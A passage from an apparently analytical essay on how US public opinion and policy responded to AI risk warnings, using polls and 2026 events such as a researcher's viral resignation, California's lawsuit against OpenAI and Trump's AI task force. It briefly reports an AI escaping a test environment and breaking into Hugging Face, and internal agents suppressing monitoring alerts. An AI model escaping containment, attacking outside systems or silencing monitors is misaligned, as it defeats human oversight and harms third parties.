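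Neither experiment shows that safety groups should stop talking about extinction. They measured how the general public responded, but a movement can also succeed through a few patrons, experts and legislators, who may respond differently. People recruited through a concrete harm may also stop campaigning once a company fixes it, and never support rules on catastrophic risk.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

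Some critics of the safety movement fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risk, about immediate harms or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

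This is good evidence that people can worry more about one AI risk without worrying less about others. It is weaker evidence about politics, where time is limited. A congressional committee that spends its autumn on loss of control has fewer weeks for hiring algorithms. Reading a few headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. The result does help a coalition of safety advocates and groups with more immediate complaints, because it suggests that each can make its case without drawing attention away from the others.

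### China and innovation

The industry's usual arguments against regulation are that it would slow innovation and let China win. Americans consider both concerns less important than safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on control and innovation but disagreed more about competition with other countries, so the argument about China may persuade Republicans more than Democrats.

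People who rank China low could still change their minds if told that a particular bill would give it the lead. A 2025 Gallup poll comes closer to testing this. It found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI's abilities developed more slowly, but it did not mention a rival that would keep going at full speed. In a better test, researchers would describe the same bill to everyone, read half of them the warning about China, and compare the two groups' support. They could add a third group that hears both the warning and a reply, since voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides.

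In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 69 per cent of voters in contested House districts gave priority to keeping AI out of enemies' hands. A company could use this fear of rivals to argue against slowing down, and a safety group could use it to argue for export controls and rules against the theft of models.

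## Whether alarming AI events changed policy

The third prediction is that law catches up with the public's wishes when attention rises and falls behind again when attention fades. Testing it requires a dated series of alarming events and a record of how people and officials reacted to each, which a single poll can't provide. AI events since 2023 make this test possible, and four of them occurred between April and November 2026. In those months the White House set up a task force and California sued OpenAI, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI.

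### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause, and in May scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 US adults on 3 April, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a sudden ten-point rise in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival.

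The American figure then fell slowly. It was 43 per cent when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, and 36 per cent in a survey from the end of 2024 described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* If that survey is comparable with the first two, concern fell by ten points in 20 months. According to YouGov, it was rising again in 2025, before any of the events of 2026.

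General unease about AI persisted after 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 51, 50 and 52 per cent in the next three years.

The federal government lost interest much faster than the public. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025, at a time when about half of Americans were still more worried than excited about AI.

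The state laws fit the third prediction poorly because California and New York enacted them in late 2025, between the alarm of 2023 and the events of 2026. But Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of California's law, 11 months after the pause letter. If the letter helped start that process, the law came two and a half years after the letter, and a study of only the first few weeks would have missed the effect.

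### Two warnings about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Few voters seem to have noticed. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, 1 per cent named advancing technology in April and less than half a per cent did so from May to July (*Most Important Problem*). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

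Officials were paying more attention. AIPI (2026), which campaigns for AI rules, told its poll respondents in June that the federal government had been working with major companies to test their most advanced models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to such tests in 2024, so Mythos may have extended an existing practice. The tests focus on national security, which gives officials a reason to want them even if voters don't ask for them.

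On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. This fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported the same day that Chris Fall, the head of the government's AI safety agency, had just resigned after three months, with no reason given.

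Campaigners found the Hugging Face break-in useful. Engagious (2026), a research firm that tested messages about AI in August, had not expected to need a real example of harm to make catastrophic risk plausible, but found that the story "made a real difference". Conservatives in the tests grudgingly accepted regulation. However, the round that introduced the story also used a new script, which admitted that AI risk can sound like science fiction, so the script may explain part of the difference.

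The share of people who put technology first hardly changed. Gallup's figure was 1 per cent in both August and September. In a typical sample of 1,000, a rounded 1 per cent is between five and 15 people.

### California's lawsuit

The clearest official response to the break-in came from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who opened an investigation afterwards and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the break-in "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says he argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them.

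OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Bonta also described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Public nuisance is an old legal claim, so Bonta didn't have to wait for a legislature. The suit took nearly four months to prepare, while 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the first duties under SB 53. SB 53 may add little in such a case, because it generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured.

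Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. In October the company disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. If a law required every developer to disclose such incidents, secretive companies would lose that advantage.

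### A resignation with 150 million views

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought neither was acting responsibly. A Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima adds that colleagues were using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the stage AI had reached. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

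Coxon's post had more than 70 million views by the next day, according to PBS News Hour, and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so fewer people read it. Earlier resignation posts attracted far less interest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

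Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to ban state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The British government replied that no country could tackle the risks alone and that its AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's newest model before release, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

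Most of these reactions were statements, which politicians can make with little effort or risk. Forlini complained that Coxon never explained what anyone should do about the danger. Politicians who wanted to act had to look elsewhere for a proposal.

### Trump's changes of position

On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Republicans had some reason to feel safe on the issue at the time. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll, published on 15 September, in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI.

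Support for Trump's own AI policy was weaker. In *Trump and AI*, the poll taken on 15 and 16 September, only 40 per cent of Republicans approved of it and 42 per cent were unsure. Among all likely voters, most wanted safety to come first, but 55 per cent thought Trump put innovation first and 13 per cent thought he put safety first.

On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" in a post that repeated the word "hoax". *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’* (Earle, 2026) quotes him as promising not to "hinder or stifle" the industry while using the existing criminal justice system to look for "BAD". He met the heads of the largest AI companies about a week later, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

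On 4 October the project became the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no statutory authority. It lists Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, as one of the four leaders.

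Three days after the announcement, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters still wanted new regulations.

In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

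The president's two statements are compatible, because he could want a few guardrails and still oppose strict rules. The order of events fits the view that he softened for the election and hardened afterward, but his speech to foreign leaders may also have been a warning against regulating American companies. His task force's demands are probably a better guide to policy than his wording. By early December, the task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, which went further than anything he had offered before the vote.

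### Warnings from staff in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

By 5 December officials had had only 11 days to react, and the three federal plans then in circulation are too detailed to have been written from scratch in that time. No repeated poll covers the period yet either, so we cannot use this event to test the prediction until 2027.

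### The election, electricity and jobs

Many other things were pushing politicians to pay attention to AI in 2026. In January, before any of the year's four warnings, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance in a year than any other.

Electricity costs were one reason opinion turned against data centres. In a poll early in the year, reported by RealClearPolling, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, ahead of blackouts at 24 per cent and lost jobs at 21 per cent. Lichtenberg reports that three pollsters and trackers dated the turn against data centres to February and March. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Worry about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans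 and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

The evidence on jobs is less consistent. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73 per cent. YouGov (2026) found 63 per cent in February, which had not changed significantly since the previous September.

The November election, with every House seat up, would also have given candidates reason to talk about an unpopular industry even if Coxon had kept his job. Yet on the eve of the vote, the cost of living was still far ahead of AI among voters' concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

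The content of an official's response helps somewhat to separate these causes. When the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict data centres over the summer, they were probably responding to complaints about electricity and land. Bonta's suit concerns the break-in and came after the election, so neither utility bills nor a wish to win votes that November explains it well. The task force is harder to attribute to one cause. Its name suggests a response to warnings about superintelligence, but Trump's post announcing the first version also complained about the "crazed Data Center attack".

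### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A before-and-after comparison measures an event's effect together with everything else that changed in the same period. To isolate the event's effect, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Drug researchers estimate this with a control group, but there is no control group for estimating how US policy would have developed in 2026 without a break-in or a resignation.

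Any estimate of how the summer's events affected public opinion depends on what we assume would have happened without them. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in late September, the figure was 53 per cent. If opinion would otherwise have stayed at its March level, the events had no visible effect. But if the earlier rise of about a point a month would have continued, the figure would have reached 61 per cent without the events, so they apparently made people less worried, which is hard to believe.

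Comparing results from different pollsters is even more misleading. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71 per cent in YouGov's May poll and 64 per cent in AP-NORC's September poll. Treating these as before-and-after measurements would imply that a break-in and a viral warning reduced public concern by seven points.

The table therefore uses only questions that the same organisation repeated.

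| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (Gallup) | Under 0.5% in July 2026 | 1% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
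| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |

Only the liberals changed their views much. Everyone could learn about Coxon's post and the break-in, so if they had driven the change, conservatives should have changed their views too, unless they trusted Trump when he called the danger a hoax. The YouGov comparison also covers three years, and much else happened in that time. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another poll, taken from 18 to 21 September, which found the same division, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

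Even after the break-in, 52 per cent of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

The three resignations offer a rough control because Leike, Sharma and Coxon said much the same thing to different audiences. Coxon's wording therefore can't explain the hundredfold difference in views between his post and Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that the data-centre backlash had prepared the audience. The break-in, which happened between the last two resignations, may have done so too.

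Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for the process by which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and chance may decide which post starts it. For the third prediction, this means that Coxon's post was partly a result of rising attention. A study that attributed everything politicians did in September to the post would wrongly credit it with the effects of that attention.

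Researchers would get better evidence by asking the same question every week and checking whether the answers shift abruptly on the date of the event. They could also follow individual officials. An investigation that began because of a particular attack, as Bonta's did, is better evidence of cause than a national average.

### From attention to law

In Kingdon's theory, attention produces law when someone already has a proposal. Europe had a draft AI law before ChatGPT existed, and in 2023 its Parliament added duties for the models behind such systems. In Washington, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act was already circulating in July 2026, before Coxon resigned. A draft may be necessary, but having one was not enough to pass the FRONTIER Act by December.

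Insiders also supply information that a diffuse public lacks. Citizens cannot inspect an unreleased model, and officials depend on what companies tell them. Lichtenberg reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The industry cannot easily dismiss such people as ignorant. But they can speak only about what they have seen, and many hold shares that give them a reason to stay quiet or to prefer rules that suit their employer.

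Companies can often block regulation by delaying it. The current federal bills lapse in January, so opponents only need to stall them until then. Safety groups would then have to find the money to start again in the new Congress, while the industry's super PAC still has $20 million left from this election.

How well waiting works depends on how fast attention falls. After 2023, concern about extinction fell by half a point a month. At that rate, it would fall by about 11 points in the 23 months California took to get from a first bill to a law in force. Many people would still be worried, so a legislator who kept working on the issue would still have the public's agreement. But public agreement had been widespread all along, and hardly anyone named AI in response to Gallup's open question, so attention had little room to fall.

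The events are also coming closer together. Nearly three years separated the extinction statement of May 2023 from the restriction of Mythos. After that, the gaps were about three months, seven weeks and 11 weeks. If this pace continues, a company that waits for one alarm to fade may face the next when legislators already have drafts from the last. People could also get used to the alarms. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried in June that only a crisis would make voters care. The break-in seems not to have been a big enough crisis, since Gallup's figure was still only 1 per cent in September.
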